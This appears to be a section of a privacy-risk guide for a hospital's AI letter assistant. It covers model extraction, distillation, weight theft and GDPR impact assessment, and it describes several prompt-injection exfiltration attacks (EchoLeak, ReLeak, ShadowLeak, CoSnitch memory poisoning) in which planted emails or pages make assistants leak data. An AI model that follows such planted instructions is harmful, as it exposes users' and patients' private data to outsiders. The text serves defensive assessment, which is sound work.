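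OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding probabilities doesn't stop the attack if customers can still adjust scores. Without probabilities, the best method of Carlini and colleagues needed 3.7 queries on average to recover a score, compared with a quarter of a query with them. Removing customers' ability to adjust scores stops the attack, but some customers had legitimate uses for it, such as keeping a model's output to a fixed format.

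The stolen layer is a small part of the model, about 131 million weights or 2% of the total in the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the next layer and no immediate practical use for the one they had. If the hospital's assistant runs on an open model, its hidden size is already in the public documentation.

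### Distillation and what it copies

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a large number of prompts, keeps the good answers and trains the student to make this quantity small:

−log q(y | x)

x is a prompt, y is the teacher's answer, and q is the probability that the student gives to exactly that answer. This is ordinary fine-tuning, with another model's text in place of human writing. Distillation needs no scores and no knowledge of the teacher's design, which is why the interface changes of 2024 did nothing to prevent it.

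The student learns what the prompts bring out. If someone asked the hospital's assistant only for letters about hip operations, the student would learn their tone, order and standard advice, but little about transplant letters. It wouldn't receive the teacher's weights, and its other abilities would still depend on its own earlier training. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, similarly states that distillation can transfer selected skills to a cheaper model but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

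One of its examples shows how little text a project may need. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, an already capable model with 72 billion parameters.

Distillation probably copies a model's skills without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's protections against uses such as weapons development. This is plausible, because a student model trained only on helpful answers has seen no examples of refusal. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument and presents it without measurements.

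### The dispute of 2026

Companies regularly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict using their outputs to build competing systems.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Google described a case involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

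Later figures were larger. Anthropic told US lawmakers in a letter, reported by Lawfare, that operators affiliated with Alibaba had produced 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives 151 million for one Alibaba operation, but it is an automated summary of another outlet's story, so the figure needs some caution.

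The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI followed in September with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, though they accept that the technique itself is legitimate and useful.

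China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) quote a spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Chen and Li also object that the agencies published no evidence. According to AsiaOne, a US official considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. AsiaOne also cites two people familiar with the Chinese developers, who called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

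The evidence of large-scale collection is fairly strong, at least for the companies Anthropic investigated. Anthropic matched request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, although outsiders can't check this. The agencies' advisory is less careful. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1.

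It is much harder to say how much the Chinese models gained. Query volumes are a poor measure, since the Shanghai project used only 5,000 selected answers and a careless campaign could waste millions of queries. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives mixed evidence. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed the delay to Z.AI's next flagship model on better safeguards against distillation. But in the same week, Z.AI released another model, built on an existing one, and said a new design let it match models about three or four times its size.

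### Stealing the weight files

An attacker can also copy the files that hold the weights, through a break-in, an insider or an unprotected backup. This gives the attacker the exact parameters without any queries, so query limits don't prevent it. The table doesn't count this as model extraction.

At two bytes per weight, a model with seven billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. If the hospital fine-tuned an open model with LoRA, the thief needs only the additional weights, perhaps less than 100 megabytes, and can download the rest legally. Any traces of the 40,000 discharge letters would be in those additional weights.

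To guard the weights as closely as the letters, the hospital needs to encrypt the weight files, restrict who can copy them, log every download and watch for large transfers out of the network. It should apply the same rules to old versions and test copies, which staff easily forget.

### Restricting scores, watching queries and marking text

The hospital loses almost nothing by keeping scores and probabilities out of the interface, because doctors and patients need only the letters. Withholding them slows exact copying of small models and, together with a ban on score adjustments, blocks the known attack on the last layer. It has no effect on distillation, which works with finished text. The hospital's own testers still need the probabilities to measure memorisation, so they should get them through a separate internal connection.

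Monitoring is the main defence against distillation. Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar prompts aimed at a few valuable skills, and for accounts that act together or share payment methods. Each prompt may look harmless by itself. Limits on each account are of little use because 28.8 million exchanges spread over 45 days and 25,000 accounts average about 26 a day per account, no more than a busy office worker might send. The operators also mix their queries with those of unrelated customers, and replace accounts as fast as the company bans them.

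A company has to compare queries across many accounts to find such a campaign, and the US agencies want companies to share what they find with one another. Carlini and colleagues point out that pooling all users' queries creates a privacy risk. If the hospital calls a supplier's model, its queries contain patients' names and diagnoses. The hospital should find out how long the supplier keeps them to detect extraction and who else receives them.

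The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers to make the stolen material less useful. A hospital assistant could be mistaken for a distiller because it sends the same system prompt thousands of times, follows a fixed template and asks for one narrow kind of text, which is close to the pattern Anthropic describes as the mark of a distillation attack. If the supplier then quietly degraded its answers, doctors might not notice that the letters had become less reliable. The hospital should ask for a contractual promise that the supplier will block suspicious traffic openly and never secretly alter answers.

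Watermarking leaves a hidden statistical mark in a model's text. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, with a new division at each token, and the software slightly favours one half. Ordinary text uses favoured tokens about half the time. Anyone with the key can count them and calculate

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

where n is the number of tokens, g is the number of favoured ones, and z measures how far the count is from chance. In a letter of 300 tokens with 180 favoured ones, z is about 3.5, which would happen by chance less than once in 3,000 letters.

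A student model trained on marked text may pick up a weak version of the same preference. If it uses favoured tokens only 51% of the time, the preference can't be detected in a text as short as a letter, but 40,000 tokens of its output would give a z-score of 4. The owner of the original model could then argue that the student had learned from it.

The watermark provides evidence after the copying but doesn't prevent it. A distiller can weaken it by rewording the answers or mixing them with other data. Someone who steals the weights can run them without the software that adds the watermark. Watermarking also depends on a free choice between words, which a discharge letter often doesn't allow. The software must never change a drug name or dose to fit the watermarking key, so it would have to leave the most important parts of the letter unmarked.

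### When the hospital can rate this row low

Model extraction usually harms the company that paid for the model. That loss is commercial, so it falls outside the DPIA. For example, no patient would be worse off if a competitor trained a system to write letters in the hospital's style.

That changes when a model stores records by design. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a less common variant of logistic regression that makes predictions by comparing each new input with selected training examples. They solved for those examples as well as the weights, and recovered recognisable images of handwritten digits from the training data. If the hospital used such a model to compare new patients with former ones, copying the model would also copy those former patients' data. The hospital should then rate the severity as it would a theft of the records.

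A faithful copy can also endanger patients indirectly, because the attacker can run membership inference or model inversion on it without query limits or logs. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to copy a face recognition model covering 40 people, then reconstructed all 40 faces offline. Attacking the original directly takes about 20,600 queries per face, so copying the model first takes fewer queries in total when the attacker wants three or more faces.

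A distilled copy of the letter assistant is much less useful for this. The student learns only from finished letters, so most of the small differences in probability that reveal membership are probably lost. If one of the teacher's answers contains a memorised letter, the data has already leaked, and the leak belongs under training data extraction. Copying the input filter is the more realistic concern, since an attacker could use the copy to practise evading the filter.

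Distillation can also expose patient data if a supplier is dishonest. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026), Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories diverted their own customers' prompts to Claude and passed off the answers as their own, exposing sensitive military and government data. A hospital with such a supplier would be sending patient data to another company without knowing it. In the CNIL's terms, this is illegitimate access, and the DPIA should record it as a supplier risk even if no one would gain from copying the hospital's own model.

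For the letter assistant, the hospital can rate copying through queries as low if users see only finished text, the model doesn't look up stored training records to make its predictions, and the tests for memorised letters have found nothing serious. Theft of the weight files needs its own entry with a higher severity, because the thief could test any letter against the weights for years. The hospital should reconsider the low rating if it gives a research partner access to token probabilities, and drop the rating before publishing the weights, since anyone could then download them.

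## Theft of prompts, documents and account data from a running system

The table's three exfiltration attacks target the training data or the model. But a running assistant also handles data that was never in training, and a thief can take it without learning anything about the weights. In the hospital, this live data includes:

- conversations, meaning what doctors and patients type and the answers they get;
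- the system prompt;
- the files that the search software copies into the prompt, such as this morning's blood test;
- saved memory, if the assistant keeps notes about a user from one conversation to the next;
- the logins and access keys that let the assistant use other systems, such as the hospital's mail.

*A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026) compared four surveys of privacy in generative AI and found that only one considered complete systems. The others concentrated on training data or on prompts.

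Live data is also easier to copy than training data. An attacker may need thousands of attempts to get a memorised discharge letter, but a patient's current file is in the prompt word for word, so the model can repeat it on the first attempt.

### EchoLeak: an email that could take data out of Copilot

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, which Aim Security discovered in January 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who has no account at the victim's company and can only send it an email.

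The email contains instructions meant for the assistant. Later, an employee asks Copilot an ordinary question about work. The search software adds the email and internal documents to the prompt. The model follows the instructions, picks out sensitive details and puts them into a web address in its answer. The employee's program automatically contacts that address to load a picture, which sends the details to the attacker's server.

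The employee doesn't have to open the email or click anything, and would notice at most a picture that failed to load. Copilot had protections against hidden instructions, outside links and unapproved websites, but Aim Security got past all of them. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. The company found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers.

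### Why the theft needs three conditions

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls the combination behind EchoLeak the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Without malicious text, an outsider can't tell the assistant what to look for. If the assistant can't access private data, it may follow the outsider's instructions but has nothing worth stealing. If it can't send data out, the data appears only on the screen of an employee who is already allowed to see it.

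The hospital can't remove all outside text, because its letters have to take account of other clinics' findings. But it could leave referral letters out of simpler tasks, such as appointment reminders.

Each letter concerns one patient, so the software can limit the private data much further by restricting each request to that patient's file. An attacker who uses a hidden instruction could then steal one file at most. But doctors can no longer ask the assistant to compare patients.

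The easiest defence is usually to block the routes by which data can leave. The hospital can display answers as plain text, stop the program from loading pictures, and let the mail system send letters only to addresses already on record. But the hospital still has to send letters, and these can carry data out too. If it routinely sends a copy to the referring clinic, someone there could plant an instruction that makes the program add the patient's psychiatric history to a letter about a hip. The doctor who approves the letter therefore has to check whether each recipient should know everything in it.

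The three conditions describe theft by an outsider. A patient who attacks the restricted version types the malicious text and receives the answer directly, so two of the conditions are always met. The only protection for other patients' current data is then the limit on which files the software searches.

### Closing one channel leaves others open

On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, together called ReLeak. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), all three started with an email that the victim didn't have to open. Each attack sent data out by a different route: a picture's address, a link to a saved file, or program code. Microsoft closed the routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and the researchers know of no use of the attacks outside research.

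One of the protections that failed was a documented block on outgoing traffic, so an operator has to test such a block rather than rely only on the manual. The team had exposed a similar flaw about a year earlier, and Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes it as saying that "too little progress has been made".

Other companies' products have had the same problem. *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a flaw, since fixed, that let crafted content bypass the restrictions of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and send chats out. *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that text in a project's files could make Amazon's coding assistant Kiro leak data once the user opened the project and sent the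 assistant a message.

A customer may not be able to see data being stolen through an AI agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on a ChatGPT research agent connected to a Gmail account. An email made the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and send it to the attacker's web address. The attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The request carrying the data came from the provider's servers, so neither the user's browser nor the company's own monitoring would necessarily show it.

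If a supplier runs the hospital's assistant, the supplier has to close such a channel, because the hospital's firewall can't. Microsoft recommends limiting outside calls to a list of approved destinations and removing sensitive content before data leaves the system. The list needs care too, because in EchoLeak the data left through a service that Copilot's list allowed.

Stolen emails can also give a thief access to accounts that the assistant has no connection to. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Varonis showed that an attack they called SearchLeak could take emails, calendar details and files from Copilot's search after a single click on a genuine Microsoft link. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) adds that the thief could get one-time login codes. Many services send these codes by email, so a thief who already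 has a doctor's password for another system might need only the code to log in.

### Search that ignores access rights

Data can reach the wrong person without any attack. Suppose the hospital's search software uses one login that can open every file. A receptionist asks the assistant why a patient missed an appointment, and the software finds the best answer in psychiatric notes that the receptionist can't open in the ordinary records system.

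ANSSI says that a system's answers must respect each user's access restrictions. An instruction in the system prompt not to reveal psychiatric notes doesn't achieve this. Liao and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 revealed private information in 39% of situations where people would not have, and ChatGPT did in 57%. Those models are old, and current ones may do much better, but the search software can enforce the access restrictions every time.

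The software should apply the user's access rights before it searches. If it first picks the ten best passages from all the hospital's records and then removes nine that a receptionist is not allowed to see, the answer will be poor because it draws on only one passage. The gap in the results may also reveal that restricted notes exist.

Copied documents need the same access restrictions as the originals. When the software loads a patient file into the vector database, it must also copy the list of people who may open the file and keep that list up to date. If it updates the list only at midnight, a doctor who changes departments at noon can open the old department's patient files for another 12 hours.

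### Leaks between users

Some systems cache answers and reuse them when a similar question comes in. If the hospital did this carelessly, a patient who asked "When is my next appointment?" could get the answer stored for somebody else. The system therefore has to tie each stored answer to one user.

A shared key-value cache, which holds the model's intermediate results, can leak information about prompts through response times. When two prompts begin with the same text, the server can reuse its work on that part and respond sooner. Someone who guesses how another person's prompt began, including a patient's name, may be able to confirm the guess from a faster response. The hospital can share stored results for the system prompt, which is the same for everyone, and give each user a separate cache for everything after it. Prompts that repeat a colleague's text will then take slightly longer.

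Faults in login handling can expose whole conversations. In *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session*, Ofonagoro (September 2026) reported a fault that allowed access from one account to another. The hospital can test for this type of fault by running sessions for two invented patients at the same time under heavy load and checking whether either patient's details appear in the other's answers.

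### System prompts and saved memory

Theft of a system prompt is often called prompt leaking. Reddy and Gujral trace the term to work by Perez and Ribeiro in 2022. The attacker learns the operator's rules, which can help in planning how to evade them.

Attempts to extract data from an AI agent can come from a business that its operator has chosen to deal with, as well as from criminals. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported in December that Alibaba Cloud had sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and their operating instructions. The company had done this as part of its measures against abuse, and it promised to stop.

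A stolen system prompt need not harm patients if the hospital writes it assuming that outsiders will see it. The prompt should contain no passwords or access keys. It also shouldn't contain a rule such as "letters to these five patients go to the chief physician first", because the patients' names would be personal data. The approval software can hold the list instead.

Saved memory can contain personal data and can also keep an attack going. In the CoSnitch attack on the personal version of Copilot, a web page contained hidden instructions. When a user asked for a summary of the page, those instructions wrote the attacker's directives into the user's saved memory. According to the United Nations University, the directives remained after password changes and a switch to another device. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 18 August 2026.

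Malicious text planted in an assistant's memory is present in every later conversation, so an attacker only has to wait until the user works with something private. The letter assistant doesn't need to remember anything about a doctor between letters, so the hospital can switch memory off.

### Logs, suppliers and browsers

Browser extensions caused the largest known losses of conversations in 2026, without manipulating a model. In January, security researchers found two extensions that copied whole ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations and sent them to unknown operators every 30 minutes. Tech Newsday's *Malicious browser extensions are harvesting ChatGPT conversations at massive scale* (2026) reports that the two had more than 900,000 users in total. The hospital can block unapproved extensions on staff computers, but it cannot control the browsers patients use at home.

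In October, the news site Cybernews found that an AI service called 302.ai had left files open on the internet. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) puts the total at 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 AI chat logs with personal information. Nobody has confirmed that a criminal copied the files. The number of people affected is unclear because one person can have many chats.

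A breach at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, exposed AI chats from customers of Notion, which makes software for shared documents. Notion had used Fireworks partly to sort its customers' chats by topic or type, so that the customers could see how their staff used AI. *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Fireworks had contractually promised to keep no data but kept some. On 24 October, attackers who had broken into a cloud provider used that access to reach Fireworks' machines.

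Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that on 2 November, Fireworks said the attackers had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Four days later, Fireworks warned that they might have accessed customer data too. Notion received the final list on 8 November and contacted the affected customers the next day, 16 days after the intrusion. The attackers had taken chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, the shared areas where teams keep their documents.

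Most of the transcripts had no label identifying the writer, but that would do little to protect patients, because a request for a discharge letter contains the patient's name. Chats may also contain passwords, and Notion advised affected customers to replace any they had typed in. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) later reported that access keys for other companies' services had also been exposed.

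Between July and November, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to popular AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake login details that would raise an alarm if anyone used them. The security newsletter *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that third parties opened the addresses and tried the logins. It doesn't give the share of prompts that leaked, so we can't calculate a leak rate from it. But the hospital could use the same method by adding an invented patient to the system, with an email address that nobody has any reason to write to.

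By comparison, researchers found EchoLeak and ReLeak before anyone is known to have used them for theft. The hospital should therefore spend at least as much effort on storage and suppliers as on hidden instructions. It still shouldn't rule out theft by hidden instruction, because an attack like ShadowLeak may leave no trace that the victim can see, whereas a stolen database tends to turn up for sale or in a ransom demand.

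### Manipulation as the means, exfiltration as the result

EchoLeak fits two families in the threat table because the attacker manipulates the assistant to exfiltrate data. In GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, a public record of the flaw, the title of Microsoft's advisory describes it as an "Information Disclosure Vulnerability", and the record classifies the underlying weakness as injection.

An analyst who must choose one cell for the attack could easily go wrong. An entry under "reprogramming" emphasises the changed behaviour and may omit the stolen files. None of the three attacks under exfiltration matches. Entering the attack in both families avoids this but makes one risk look like two, which distorts any count or total score.

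ANSSI's wider definition of exfiltration, which includes user data, partly solves this problem. In one of its scenarios, an attacker retrieves other users' queries, so an analyst using this definition will at least consider what happens to live conversations. However, ANSSI defines exfiltration as the theft of information about an AI system, and a patient's file doesn't fit that description. Retrieved files appear only in ANSSI's description of confidentiality, as "additional internal data". The definition also leaves out how the thief got in, which the hospital has to know to choose a remedy.

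The simplest repair is to keep ANSSI's definition, add retrieved files, saved memory and access keys to it, and give each scenario one row with separate columns for means and result:

| Scenario | Means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in a referral letter sends a patient's file to a stranger | Manipulation (reprogramming) | Theft of live data |
| A receptionist's question brings up psychiatric notes | None: the search ignores access rights | Disclosure of live data |
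| Intruders copy conversations from a supplier | Ordinary break-in | Theft of live data |
| A patient's repeated questions bring out a memorised letter | Queries, perhaps with evasion | Training data extraction |

Each row then counts once. The table also has room for accidents, which ANSSI's definition leaves out because it covers only attacks.

### Live data in the hospital's DPIA

The feared event is illegitimate access. Losing this data is usually worse than losing anything stored in the model's weights, because it is current and complete, carries the patient's name, and can be recognised as genuine without statistical analysis. The hospital should base severity on the most sensitive files that a single request can reach and on how many patients they concern. Restricting each request to one file reduces the number of patients affected, but not the harm to a patient whose file leaks.

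Security scores for software flaws can't replace this rating. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft gave SearchLeak 6.5 and the database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). The scores describe a flaw in a product and don't reflect whether a particular customer keeps sensitive data in it, such as psychiatric notes.

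A rare fault can still be a significant risk. Microsoft warns against multiplying a high impact by a low likelihood and then dismissing the result. If 600 staff each make 20 requests a day on 250 working days, the assistant handles three million requests a year, so a one-in-a-million fault will happen about three times a year.

Where copies of the data end up depends on who runs the model. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), a report for the EDPB meant to complement a DPIA, therefore treats the data flows of each type of service separately. The hospital should trace one real request through every supplier, including those its own supplier uses, and ask each for evidence that it deletes the data, because the Fireworks case shows that a promise in a contract isn't enough.

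A theft of live data may also oblige the hospital to notify the authority and the patients, under rules that the next section explains. The hospital must then work out whose data was stolen. Names in the logs make this easier but increase the harm if someone steals the logs. The hospital can reduce this conflict by giving each request a random number in the log and keeping the list that links numbers to patients in a separate system with its own access rights. It also has to remove names from the logged text, because they would identify patients despite the random numbers.

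## Using the table in a data protection impact assessment

The hospital can use the threat table to list what attackers might do to its assistant. For the DPIA, it must also work out whom each attack would harm, how badly and how easily, and what to do about it.

### From an attack to a rated risk

The CNIL's chain from a source of risk to an effect on people also includes the threat, which is the way someone exploits the weakness. In the CNIL's example, a competitor bribes an employee who has access to the customer file, and the employee emails it out. The feared event is illegitimate access, and the effect on customers is unwanted advertising.

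In one possible scenario for the hospital, a patient's former partner has a login and one of the patient's old discharge letters (source of risk). The model has memorised some of the letters it was trained on (weakness). The former partner repeatedly asks it to continue the old letter (threat) until it produces the patient's latest diagnosis (illegitimate access), then tells the patient's employer (impact).

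For AI systems, the CNIL's laboratory suggests five questions: who might attack, how, why, which data they are after, and what would happen to the people concerned. The second question takes the most work. It covers whether the attack comes during training or production, what the attacker knows, what limits them, and what else they could do. Many attacks need unlimited queries or confidence scores, which an operator can withhold. Assessors can easily forget the attacker's alternatives. Someone who wants patient data may find an ordinary break-in simpler and more certain than an attack on the model.

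The analyst then rates severity and likelihood, each on four levels. The severity column below follows the CNIL, while the likelihood column contains the invented hospital's own definitions:

| Level | Severity for the people concerned | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | A few inconveniences at most, which they overcome easily | Several unlikely things would have to happen together |
| Limited | Significant inconveniences, which they can overcome with some difficulty | It takes rare skill or rare access |
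| Significant | Significant consequences, which they should overcome, but with serious difficulty | Someone with ordinary access could manage it, or it has happened to similar systems |
| Maximum | Significant or even irreversible consequences, which they may not overcome | Anyone could do it easily, or it will probably happen within a year |

The hospital has to set the ratings itself. The 2025 EDPS guidance on generative AI leaves them to the controller, and the EDPB only asks organisations to explain what each level means.

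### Where attacks go in the EDPB's template

The EDPB took comments on its DPIA template until 9 June 2026 and does not appear to have published a final version by early December. It plans for every national authority to adopt the finished template, as its only one or as a master that national templates must be compatible with (EDPB, 2026). Organisations don't have to use it, according to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency*. That could change under a proposed EU law, described in *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* by the law firm Matheson, which would have the European Commission adopt a common template and method.

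The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) assigns accidental, unlawful or abnormal events, including software bugs, wrong access rights, misuse by staff and outside attacks, to section 4.1.1 of the template, so every attack in the threat table goes there. Section 3.1 is for risks that exist "even if everything works exactly as designed", such as those from keeping data for too long.

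The same harm can belong in section 3.1 or section 4.1.1, depending on its cause. Suppose a letter about a hip operation reveals a patient's psychiatric history to the referring clinic. If the hospital designed its letters to include the full medical history, the risk belongs in section 3.1, and the remedy is to shorten the letters. The risk belongs in section 4.1.1 if a hidden instruction made the assistant add the history, in which case the remedy is better security.

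Section 4.1.1 must cover at least the CNIL's three feared events, so the hospital can add "use of data for an unauthorised purpose" for cases such as the implant manufacturer's brochure.

In the EDPB's template, "inherent risk" already accounts for the measures that the controller planned from the start, whereas many security specialists use the term for the risk before any protection. The residual risk is what remains after the controller adds further measures to reduce risks that were too high. A hospital that copies a supplier's "inherent" ratings into the template could therefore count the same protection twice.

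The hospital must also state whether each measure is planned, partly in place or working, because a filter the supplier has promised for next spring can't reduce the risk on launch day.

Organisations commonly multiply likelihood by severity, as Rijo (2026), in *DPIA*, notes. With the four levels numbered 1 to 4, a leak with maximum severity and negligible likelihood scores 4 × 1 = 4. A risk that is limited on both scales also scores 2 × 2 = 4, though its consequences are far milder. The EDPB warns that a risk may be unacceptable because of its very high severity even if it is unlikely. The hospital therefore sets the highest likelihood it will accept for each level of severity:

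- maximum severity: negligible likelihood;
- significant severity: limited likelihood;
- limited severity: significant likelihood;
- negligible severity: any likelihood.

At the end of the template, the controller decides whether to abandon the project, consult the authority, go ahead as planned, or go ahead on stated conditions. The EDPB considers it good practice to publish the assessment without sensitive security information, so the hospital should leave out any test prompts that worked.

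### Legal duties that depend on attack evidence

Article 32 GDPR requires a level of security that depends partly on the state of the art and the cost of implementation, and it also mentions regular testing. Once researchers have published a cheap attack on systems like the hospital's, the hospital can hardly call it unforeseeable.

Articles 33 and 34 apply after a breach. The hospital must notify the authority without undue delay, and where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It can supply details later if it doesn't have them yet. The hospital must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is likely to be high. A supplier that processes data for the hospital must report a breach to the hospital without undue delay. These duties may change, because the reform package on which the member states agreed a position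 in October 2026 also covers reporting rules.

Research on attacks affects what the hospital has to report after a breach. It doesn't have to tell patients individually if the stolen data is unintelligible to the thief, for example because of strong encryption. The hospital shouldn't rely on this exception for unencrypted embeddings, because embedding inversion can recover text from them. A single answer that repeats part of another patient's letter is also a breach, and the hospital must record it even if the risk is too low to require a report.

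Article 35 sets the minimum contents of a DPIA, which Rijo lists as a description of the processing and its purposes, an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, an assessment of the risks to people, and the measures against those risks. The hospital must ask its data protection officer for advice and, where appropriate, ask patients or their representatives for their views. A newly published attack on the assistant's model could change the risk enough to require a review, even if the hospital hasn't altered anything.

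Under Article 36, if a high risk remains after all its measures, the hospital must consult the authority before it starts processing the data. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice, plus six more in complex cases, so a project plan should allow for 14 weeks. An organisation that skips a required DPIA or consultation can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

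Low risk ratings alone don't protect an organisation from a fine. According to Rijo, FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks low and still received a fine under Article 35.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so it covers a trained model's weights only if they count as personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) says that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. As in the EDPS guidance, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of direct extraction and the likelihood of disclosure through queries are both insignificant for every person in the training data.

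An assessment of whether a model is anonymous has to consider every means of identifying people that the controller or anyone else, including someone who obtains a leaked model, is reasonably likely to use. An output filter can't make a model anonymous, because anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the filter. Some models are designed in a way that rules out anonymity, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

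Attack tests are important evidence, but the EDPB tells authorities that passing tests against well-known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks. Authorities may expect less testing for a model that only employees can reach than for a public one. They should look for records of who tested the model, when, how and with what results, and of the ratio of training data to parameters. If the records don't show that the measures worked, an authority can conclude that the controller has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

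The opinion relies on criteria for anonymity from 2014. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), still in draft, would update those criteria. The draft was open for comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

The draft has three criteria: no record has a unique combination of details, nobody can link the data to other information about the same person, and nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about a person from the data. The last criterion matters most for a model, because the weights don't contain separate records.

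The EDPB suggests checking whether an inference comes from a person's data by comparing the results with and without that person's records. If the hospital's model advises against driving after a hip operation, it would probably do so even if it had not been trained on Mrs Martin's letter, so the advice reveals nothing about her. If the model completes her letter with a rare diagnosis only when it has been trained on the letter, the diagnosis comes from her record. Membership inference with shadow models relies on the same comparison.

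An attack can count as successful even if it works on only one person, but the attacker must have enough confidence in the result. In the EDPB's example, someone who infers the salaries of a company's employees and gets one right, but can't tell which, hasn't identified anybody. The base rate therefore matters legally as well as statistically. At the base rates assumed in the section on membership inference, most of the documents that Banaei and colleagues flagged would be false alarms, but about 91% of those that Ilić and colleagues flagged in a fine-tuned model would be genuine. The EDPB gives no threshold for confidence, but a controller would struggle to dismiss the second result.

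The hospital also can't call its model anonymous on the grounds that nobody would bother to attack it. The EDPB cautions against relying on a lack of motivation, because motives are hard to prove and can change. It doesn't treat a contractual ban as equal to a legal one, and it expects AI agents to make identification cheaper. The CNIL does ask about an attacker's motives, but it does so to estimate how likely an attack is.

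The hospital should therefore treat its fine-tuned weights as personal data, which makes theft of the weight files a personal data breach. If the hospital had called the weights anonymous and a later incident proved otherwise, it would then have to check whether it had to notify the authority and the patients.

### Who is responsible for the model and its use

The company that trained the general-purpose model is normally the controller for that training. It has to justify its use of personal data, test what the model has memorised, and tell its customers what they need to know about the remaining risks.

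The hospital is the controller for the fine-tuning and for everyday use. The EDPB expects organisations that deploy a model, even one they bought finished, to assess whether the developer trained it unlawfully, for instance by asking where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. How thorough the assessment must be depends on the risk to the people in the training data. For some high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires the provider to declare that the system complies with data protection law. Authorities may take this declaration into account, but it isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

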